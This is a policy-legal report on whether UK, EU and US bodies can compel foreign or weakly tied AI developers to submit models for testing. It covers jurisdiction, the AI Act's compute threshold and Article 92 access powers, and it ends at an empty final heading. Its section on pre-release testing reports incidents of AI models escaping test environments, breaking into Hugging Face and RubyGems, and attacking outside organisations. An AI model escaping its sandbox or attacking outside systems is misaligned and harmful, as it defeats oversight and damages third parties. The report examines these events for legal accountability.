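# Legal authority for governments to evaluate AI models from foreign or non-cooperating developers

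## What a government needs before it can test an AI model

Governments test advanced AI models to learn whether those models could help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or escape human control. The United Kingdom created the first state body for this testing in November 2023, the United States announced one the same month, and the European Union's AI Office gained enforceable powers over AI companies only in August 2026. Most of the companies that train the strongest models have their headquarters in the United States or China. The developer (the company that trains the model) is therefore usually foreign to the United Kingdom and the European Union, and the United States is in the same position with Chinese developers. Location doesn't determine whether a developer will cooperate, so a government's options depend on both.

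### What testers do and what they ask for

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a company adjusts by training the model on enormous amounts of text, code and other data. Because nobody programs the model's abilities by hand, testers have to try it to learn what it can do. An evaluation is a structured way of doing this. In a cyber evaluation, for example, testers might give the model a practice network with known weaknesses, some tools and a goal, then record how far it gets over many attempts. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could do serious harm.

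*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set four early priorities. Two concern dangerous capabilities: misuse by criminals or attackers (cyber-crime, biology, chemistry, weapons) and loss of control, where a model deceives its operators or copies itself. The others were harm to society and the strength of a system's safeguards. The department said the institute would not declare systems safe or decide whether companies could release them.

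A model that breaks into the practice network has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly or stopped too soon. Tests can therefore underestimate a model's abilities, a problem that DSIT already listed among those the institute should research. Most of what testers want from a developer would help them reduce this error.

Government evaluators want access to a model before its release, when a bad result can still change what the company does. Testing at this stage is called pre-deployment testing. Evaluators also want a version without safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters on top, so a tester who meets a refusal learns little about the underlying ability, which a determined attacker may still find a way to reach. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National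 Security Testing*, developers frequently give American testers models with reduced or removed safeguards.

A government also needs the developer's own records. DSIT observed in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies and that governments could not verify the results. Outside evaluators can use internal test results to decide where to look and to see where their own findings differ. Training details can help them tell whether the training data included the test questions, which would inflate the model's score. The amount of computation used in training also matters legally in the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and its developer then has extra duties.

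### Open-weight and closed models

How much of this the testers have to ask for depends on how the developer releases the model. A closed model stays on the computers of the developer or a licensed host, such as a cloud company, and everyone else sends it requests over the internet. A tester with an ordinary customer account sees what the public sees, including refusals, and the developer can watch the traffic, block the account, add a filter or withdraw the model.

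An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A government laboratory can run it on machines with no outside connection, study its inner workings, and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests, all without telling the developer. But the laboratory gets the model only after its release. It also usually lacks the training data and the developer's internal test results, which is why specialists distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source".

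Open release also limits what anyone can do about a worrying test result. The developer of a closed model can tighten its filters for every user at once, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes the increasingly common Chinese open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control after release, and lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British AI policy. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), similarly argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that openly distributed models leave no country "an isolated island". For these models, only a test before release could change the outcome, and testers then need the developer's help or a legal order.

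The terms "open-weight" and "closed" describe individual models, and one company may have both kinds. Google, for example, publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps its Gemini models closed.

### Jurisdiction, compulsion, access and staff

Four things decide whether a government can test a particular model properly, and it may have any of them without the rest.

Jurisdiction is legal authority over the developer. It can be based on where a company has its headquarters or where it does business. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses the second basis and covers foreign companies that sell their AI in the EU (Bertuzzi, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, Euronews). The Commons committee, by contrast, considers most developers of the most advanced models to be outside Britain's jurisdiction because they have their headquarters in the United States and China.

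A power to compel is a law that lets officials order a company to hand over documents or give access to a model, and penalize it for refusing. A government can have jurisdiction over a company without having this power. The United States has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Meta and every other company on its soil, but the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed in June 2026 does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

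Technical access means a working copy of the model, or a connection to it, with enough privileges to run the tests. A government can have this access without any legal power, but can then easily lose it. The British institute tests leading models before release because companies allow it to. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption in access at 17 days.

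The last requirement is staff. Testing takes engineers who can build the trials, computing power to run them and, for some weapons questions, secret knowledge. DSIT argued that this need for secret knowledge is why only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. The engineers can earn more in the industry they would be testing. Without them, a government with legal authority over a model could obtain documents about it but could not test it.

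### The AI Office, CAISI and UK AISI

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in January 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These are models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products. The office is the only one of the three bodies with a general power to compel developers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and seek fines. Its weakness is staffing. Bertuzzi described an office with limited resources that was competing with private companies for scarce specialists and planned to rely on a panel of scientists and on outside AI safety firms.

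The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025, and Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. A week earlier, Lutnick had said of AI models at an awards ceremony, "We're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

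On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. The centre was then renamed for a second time, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It signed its agreements and published its assessments as CAISI, so the older abbreviation is clearer for the whole period.

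CAISI cannot compel anyone to cooperate. According to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate also covers foreign adversaries' systems, including a search for backdoors. Export controls, under which one of Anthropic's models came off the market in 2026, are a separate Commerce Department power. The centre is small for the job, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. By November 2026 it had no permanent director, it had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House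 office.

The UK government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, made it permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. A minister told Parliament that the new name better matched priorities the team had always had, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That account omits a change, since DSIT's founding paper had included biased outputs and discrimination in the institute's early priorities. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet.

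The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best equipped of the three on paper. It lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of publicly funded supercomputers. But it has no power to make a company share a model, and DSIT said at the outset that the institute was not a regulator.

Whether it should have such power is now disputed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, proposed a regulator able to compel access to models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), and the Commons committee listed the missing power among its ten gaps. In October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies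 anywhere in the world and test their platforms. But in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. The reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), was that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

The two positions are compatible, because giving ministers a power they may use differs from requiring every advanced model to be tested. The September episode supports both sides. It showed that little guarantees voluntary access, but also that the US government could be the one making the decision, and a British statute would not change that.

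### Three routes to a test

A government can test a model by right, by agreement or without permission.

To test a model without the developer's consent, a government needs both a law that authorizes the test and jurisdiction. For example, Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, but the AI Office can still demand documents about a new general-purpose model that Meta places on the EU market.

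To test a model by agreement, a government needs only the developer's consent, wherever the developer is based. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release.

A government can test a model without the developer's permission only if the public can already access it. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the company released it with open weights on 16 June 2026.

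A government can test a model through an agreement with the developer, a legal order, or openly released weights, and all three routes use the same scarce staff. Agreements have so far given testers the deepest access, including to early models and versions with safeguards off, but the developer can end them. A legal order binds even a developer that would never have agreed, though only as far as the government can enforce it. Testers have almost complete freedom with an open-weight model, but they get nothing from the company's files.

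### Weakly tied developers

Some developers have worked with government testers for years. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave both UK AISI and CAISI deep access to their systems in 2025. Both companies are foreign to Britain, but British testers still examined their safeguards.

A weakly tied developer has few or no standing relationships of this kind with government institutes or independent safety evaluators. The term does not imply that a company's models are dangerous or that it has refused any request, since it may never have received one. Ties are a matter of degree, and a company can have them with one government but not another.

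The most relevant American companies are Meta, which owns Facebook, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models. xAI is a borderline case because it has had an agreement with CAISI since May 2026. The most relevant European company is Mistral, which is French and therefore foreign to the UK and the US but domestic under EU law. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (an e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

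All four Chinese companies have published open-weight models, as have Meta and Mistral. Outside testers can therefore often obtain models from companies they have little contact with, but only after public release.

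## When EU law applies to a developer outside the EU

The EU's AI Act can bind DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, although all three have their headquarters outside the EU. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). Arguments about the EU's reach are therefore mostly about whether and when a developer supplied a model in the EU.

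Under the Act, a "provider" is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. They predate the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 with the stated aim of easing problems of implementation, chiefly with the separate rules for high-risk AI systems.

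### What counts as placing a model on the market

The rules for model providers apply only to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's working test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Any current large chat model meets this test, but a model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not, however much computation its training used.

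Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". The European Commission's examples cover most ordinary ways of releasing a model. They include opening an application programming interface (API, a connection through which customers' software sends requests to the model) to EU customers, offering the model through a chatbot website, mobile app or cloud service, and copying it onto a customer's own machines.

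Uploading the weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts too, which matters most for the Chinese developers. A company that posts its weights on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can become subject to EU law without a European office, contract or paying customer. When one company uploads a model to a site run by another, the Commission treats the uploader as the provider, not the host.

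The last example on the list, a less obvious one, is a model that a company uses only for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third ..." or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This might cover a company that relied on an unreleased model to run its public products. The Commission adds that every such case needs its own assessment, so the AI Office could use the example to argue that it has authority over such a model, but its authority isn't settled.

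### When a developer excludes the EU

A developer can try to avoid the Act with a licence that forbids use in the EU, but whether this works depends on how the model reaches the EU.

A developer that itself supplies its model to a company in the EU has placed the model on the market and is its provider. Siemens, the German industrial group, has built Alibaba's Qwen models into software that manages products from design onwards, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). On the Commission's reading, Siemens would be responsible for the software and Alibaba for the model inside it.

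Suppose a Chinese developer licenses a model to a software firm in Singapore, which builds it into a customer-service product and sells the product in Germany. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the product is. By default the Chinese developer is the model's provider, even though it has never dealt with a European customer. It avoids that status only if it has excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including in products that others intend to sell there. In that case, the Singapore firm becomes the provider.

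The Commission wants someone always to be responsible for a model in use in the EU. For a government that wants to test the model, however, the Singapore firm is a poor substitute for the developer. It has a copy of the model, or access to one, but probably no training records, early versions or internal test results. It may also struggle to write the summary of training data that the Act requires of every provider.

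The guidelines discuss licence exclusions only for models first supplied outside the EU. They do not address a developer whose licence bars Europeans but whose weights are on a website where anyone in Europe can download them. The Commission could use the guidelines to argue either that the upload places the model on the EU market or that the licence means it does not.

A European firm that adapts a foreign model rarely becomes a provider itself. The Commission treats it as one only if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, and the Commission acknowledges that few adaptations come near that amount. The test is a poor guide to danger because making a model stop refusing harmful requests takes very little computation.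 Even below the threshold, the Commission could still argue that such a change made a significant difference to the model's risk.

### The systemic-risk class

A provider's obligations depend on whether its model is what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Article 51 classifies a model this way if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard changes as the technology improves, and a model's capabilities cannot be measured before training ends. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

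Under Article 52, a provider that reaches this threshold, or learns that it will, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute before they start the main run, because they have to reserve computing power in advance. Notification can therefore come months before release. The provider reports its estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.

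The provider may argue at the same time that its model does not belong in the class. It must prove that the model is not among the most advanced, for example with benchmark results. Pointing to safeguards does not help, since the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, even if the provider manages that risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

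If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can also place the model in the class itself and fine the company. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, test results and the number of business users in the EU. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

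This arrangement depends on honest reporting. The AI Office can't observe a training run in Beijing, and a developer may choose any estimation method it believes is accurate to within 30%. Outsiders can check the estimates of developers that publish technical details.

### A worked estimate for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the company released with open weights in December 2024, shows how much depends on the method. The Commission accepts two. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. Or it can count the operations that the model's design requires. For many language models a simple formula approximates this count:

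C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) on which the developer trained the model. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how the parameters should change.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting both numbers into the formula gives about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold. But the Commission offers the formula for "dense" models, in which every token passes through every parameter. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small part of the network, about 37 billion parameters. The other parameters do no work on that token, so the operations come to:

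6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the threshold. The second figure is the right one under the Commission's more general rule, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. A 30% error would raise that figure only to about 4.3 × 10^24.

The formula leaves some computation out. The Act counts everything that contributed to the model's abilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data. To reach 10^25, DeepSeek would have had to use another 6.7 × 10^24 operations on such work, twice as much as on the main run. The European Commission also treats whatever a provider later builds on the same main training run as the same model, so the total can keep rising as the provider builds on that run. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model released in January 2025, started from V3, so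 its additional training counts towards V3's total.

When a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, it can leave the computation that went into the stronger model out of its total. Its model can therefore be more capable than its reported compute suggests, which makes the threshold a weaker proxy for danger.

With V3 below the threshold, DeepSeek has no duty under the Act to notify the Commission of the model, evaluate it for systemic risk, reduce that risk, report serious incidents to the AI Office or protect the weights from theft. The Commission could change this by designating V3 as a model with systemic risk. Unless it does, DeepSeek has only the ordinary duties of a model provider, minus any that the open-source exemption removes.

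### Newer Chinese models

By the same formula, a model with 37 billion active parameters crosses 10^25 after about 45 trillion training tokens. With 100 billion active parameters, 17 trillion tokens are enough, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. A developer that has scaled up moderately since 2024 could easily be over the threshold.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but it had made no commitment. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the other criteria for systemic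 risk had moved down the list. Raising the threshold would spare the AI Office from overseeing many models that are no longer near the frontier. It would also exclude some Chinese models that the current threshold covers, unless the Commission designated them individually.

It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has notified the Commission of a model, or whether the Commission has designated one. A model's size alone does not determine whether it belongs in the class. The Commission's guidelines contain no rule that models with 70 billion parameters or more must meet all the systemic-risk duties, although the commentary on 虎嗅网 asserts this about Chinese frontier models. A dense model of that size would cross the threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

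### Open-source exemptions and the 2027 deadline

Articles 53 and 54 excuse providers of open-source models from some duties, as long as the model does not pose systemic risk.

| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with a qualifying open-source release | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
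| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

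The exemption covers fewer models than are commonly called "open". The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that require separate permission once a product has more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have included such a user limit. Narrow terms that forbid dangerous uses are acceptable if they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups of users.

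The developer must not charge for the model either. It loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own paid platform, or only on a free site that carries paid advertisements. It keeps the exemption if it sells optional support or premium versions while the model stays free to download. A Chinese company can therefore publish its weights, sell access to a hosted version and still qualify, provided customers have a real choice between the two.

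The exemption removes the parts of the law most useful to a government trying to test foreign models. The provider of a qualifying model does not have to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office or appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. The legislators reasoned that an open release already reveals a good deal, but it reveals much less about training methods and internal test results than about the weights.

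The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models already on the market before that date comply. The later deadline covers DeepSeek-V3 and every other model DeepSeek released before August 2025. The Commission applies it throughout a model's life and treats later work on the same training run as the same model, so a developer that keeps updating an old model may keep the 2027 deadline. The Commission does not require these providers to retrain a model or make it forget material where that is impossible.

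Newer models have no such grace period. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had to comply from its first day on the EU market. Enforcement began only that August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on the 24th, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The EU's authority is weakest before a model's release, which is when testers most want to see it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point. The European Commission repeats in its published FAQ that these activities are "not subject to this regulation".

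Two incidents in the summer of 2026 brought the exemption into dispute. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

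Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that an escaped agent has hardly been "put into service". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his remark and the reply of an unnamed Commission official. The official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Commission staff compare the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach also affected customers in the EU.

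The Act's text offers little support for this comparison, though it is intuitive. The exemption ends when a provider places the model on the market or puts it into service. Both are deliberate acts, and harm to someone in the EU does not amount to either. Article 2(8) also makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials in which a company tries out an AI system for its intended purpose to gather data. An accident during a laboratory test fits that description badly, even if it lets an agent loose on the internet.

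A better argument for the Commission is that some duties arise during training, which would make little sense if the Act did not apply until release. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risk from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The 2025 guidelines take the same position. They also require notification before training is complete if the provider can foresee that the model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes this as a duty of companies that know they "are developing" one of the most advanced models.

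On this argument, the breach would be the company's poor assessment of the risks of its own tests. The escape would be evidence of that failure, and a dangerous test that stayed contained could also be a breach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter described a similar theory to Bloomberg, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required after a separate incident in May, when models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. That position assumes that the duty to report serious incidents covers testing.

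Critics can answer that all these duties fall on providers, and that a company becomes a model's provider by placing the model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, and that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release. Guidelines can't add duties that the Act excludes.

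The outcome may depend on which model escaped. The exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market, so it does not cover tests of a model the company already sells. The Commission could also deny the exemption to unreleased versions from the same training run as a product on sale, since it regards them as one model. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) lists the Anthropic models involved as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. The Commission's position would be strongest for any of these that EU customers could already use at the time, and weakest for an internal model from a new training run.

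If a developer has no product in the EU, the AI Office normally could not use the lifecycle argument or the link to an existing product. It could argue only that effects in the EU are enough for the Act to apply. If the Court of Justice accepted that argument, a Chinese laboratory could come under the Act because its agent broke into a European company's servers, even if the laboratory had never released a model. The Commission's guidelines do not go that far.

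By early December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies to its requests. Even if the Commission wins, the official's promise not to enforce during the testing phase means that the AI Office would not normally demand access to a model in internal testing until the model was released, it escaped or its developer offered access.

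## How the EU requests documents and evaluates a model

The AI Act lets the AI Office learn about a model on the EU market by monitoring the provider, acting on a warning from outside experts, demanding documents, or testing the model itself. Articles 89 to 92 cover these powers in that order, and each is more intrusive than the one before. The office has held all four since 2 August 2026. By early December, the furthest the Commission was known to have gone was demanding documents.

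### Monitoring and expert alerts

Article 89 lets the office check, without suspecting a violation, whether providers follow the Act and whether companies that signed the code of practice keep to it. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the office if they describe the facts and name the rule they think the provider broke. A German software firm could use such a complaint to start a case against the Chinese developer whose model it uses. The office has opened a complaint tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

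The expert warnings come from a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. At least 80% of them must come from EU or EFTA countries, with no more than three from any one country, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Most work in universities. Article 90 allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. After informing the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, the Commission may then use its other powers, but it does not have to.

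Alerts about classification could matter for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which appears to fall below the compute threshold. Panel members can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. If they find that it performs like the strongest models, their alert could lead the Commission to classify it as a model with systemic risk.

In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its own powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026 and met in person for the first time on 23 November. It is unclear whether it has issued an alert.

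### Requests for information

The AI Office does much of its work with providers informally. In what it calls technical compliance dialogues, its staff discuss a provider's risk assessments and suggest improvements. The European Commission describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and expects to use its formal powers where they aren't enough. Mätzler, who saw the approach from the providers' side, called it very cooperative in the year before August 2026.

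Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documentation it must already keep under the Act, plus any additional information needed to assess whether it complies. For a model with systemic risk, this documentation includes two of the internal records government evaluators most want: the provider's own evaluation results and an account of its adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

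Before it sends a request, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, but the provider cannot insist on one to gain time. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider can ask for more time, but must give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm its investigation. Lawyers may answer for a provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

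The office can get much less from the provider of a qualifying open-source model below the systemic-risk class. The provider is exempt from the documentation duty, so the office can ask only for additional information to assess compliance with its remaining duties, chiefly on copyright and training data. Officials would struggle to justify a question about the model's knowledge of pathogens, for example, on that basis.

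### The two grounds for an evaluation

Documents show only what a developer tested and chose to write down, so the AI Office has to run tests to find out what a model can do. The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out two grounds for such tests.

One ground on which the AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model is to check whether its provider meets its obligations. It may do this only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, so it has to ask for documents first and be able to explain what was missing.

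The office may also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" make an alert a typical reason for an evaluation but not a condition. The office does not have to request documents first on this ground, so in an urgent case it could go straight to testing.

In both cases the office must consult the AI Board before it starts. The Board gives an opinion but has no veto. Consulting it brings officials from 27 governments into a sensitive case and may take time.

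These conditions make it hard to use Article 92 for dangerous-capability tests on a model outside the systemic-risk class. The office can evaluate such a model to check compliance, but the ordinary duties concern documentation and copyright, and cyber or biology tests would not show whether the provider has met them. The office's best argument would be that it needs to measure the model's capabilities to know whether the provider should have notified the Commission, as providers must when a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Nobody has tested that argument. For an open-weight model, the office can avoid the problem by downloading the weights, as any other laboratory can.

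### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the period for providing access and the fines for refusing. The Article required the Commission to set out the practical details in separate rules, called an implementing act.

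It has done so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) dates from 20 July 2026 and came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. It goes into much more detail than the Act. The access may include:

- a connection through an API
- "internal access", up to and beyond the level that the provider's own employees have
- the source code and the model's weights
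- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running

The decision requesting access must specify which of these the Commission wants, on what conditions and by when. It can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Testing an AI agent can take thousands of long runs, so without such standards a provider could comply with the order by offering a connection too slow to be useful.

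The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them or add filters that block those requests. Testers who use ordinary customer accounts don't have this protection.

The Commission may use outside evaluators, chosen through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider their independence, including any contracts with the provider or a competitor over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward because evaluators often gain experience with the strongest models by working with the companies that make them, though such work does not automatically disqualify them. A provider may object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the Commission decides.

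On paper, this access is deeper than a tester could expect from most voluntary agreements. A provider could argue that the implementing act goes too far, because the Act names APIs and source code but not weights or hosting infrastructure, and an implementing act cannot add to the law it implements. This would be a difficult argument because the Act also includes the broad phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools", but only the Court of Justice could settle it.

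The Commission has a weaker legal basis for interviewing staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI company employees during investigations. However, Articles 91 and 92 and the implementing act do not mention this power, so employees could probably decline.

### Safeguards-off versions and unreleased models

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing act mentions a version of the model with safeguards removed. The closest provision requires providers to ensure that access "is not subject to technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". If an evaluation measures whether a model can help build a weapon, a filter that blocks every question about weapons is such a constraint. The Commission could therefore demand that a provider turn its filters off.

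Refusals that come from training are harder to remove because they are part of the weights. Many developers keep an internal version that never had this training. If staff can use that version, the Commission has a strong claim to it under the employee-level rule. If no such version exists, the provider could argue that it has to give access to a model but not make a new one. The Commission could then request the weights and train the refusals away itself, if it had the staff and suitable machines.

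The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation. Testing whether the safeguards work requires the version the public uses, and a provider could object if officials also asked for a copy with the safeguards removed but didn't explain why.

The Commission has a weaker legal position on unreleased models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not mention release. The main obstacle to evaluating these models before release is the Act's testing exemption.

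The Commission's best textual argument for investigating a model before release relies on the systemic-risk ground. A provider may have to notify the Commission of a model months before release, so the office could argue that the model already belongs to the systemic-risk class and that the office may investigate its risks. But doing so would go against the Commission official's promise not to enforce the Act in the testing phase. Employee-level access doesn't help either. It applies only to the model named in the decision, so inspectors examining a released model gain no right to see the next one, even if the same employees are working on both.

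So far the EU has depended on developers' consent to access early or restricted models, with mixed results. According to IAPP, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model in 2026 while EU officials were considering the cyber risks of such systems. Anthropic offered Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried European officials, to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. But The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in late July that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to obtain some advanced models, including Mythos. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had promised that the Commission would get access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began. The Commission has not announced a formal request for the model.

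### The first requests, August 2026

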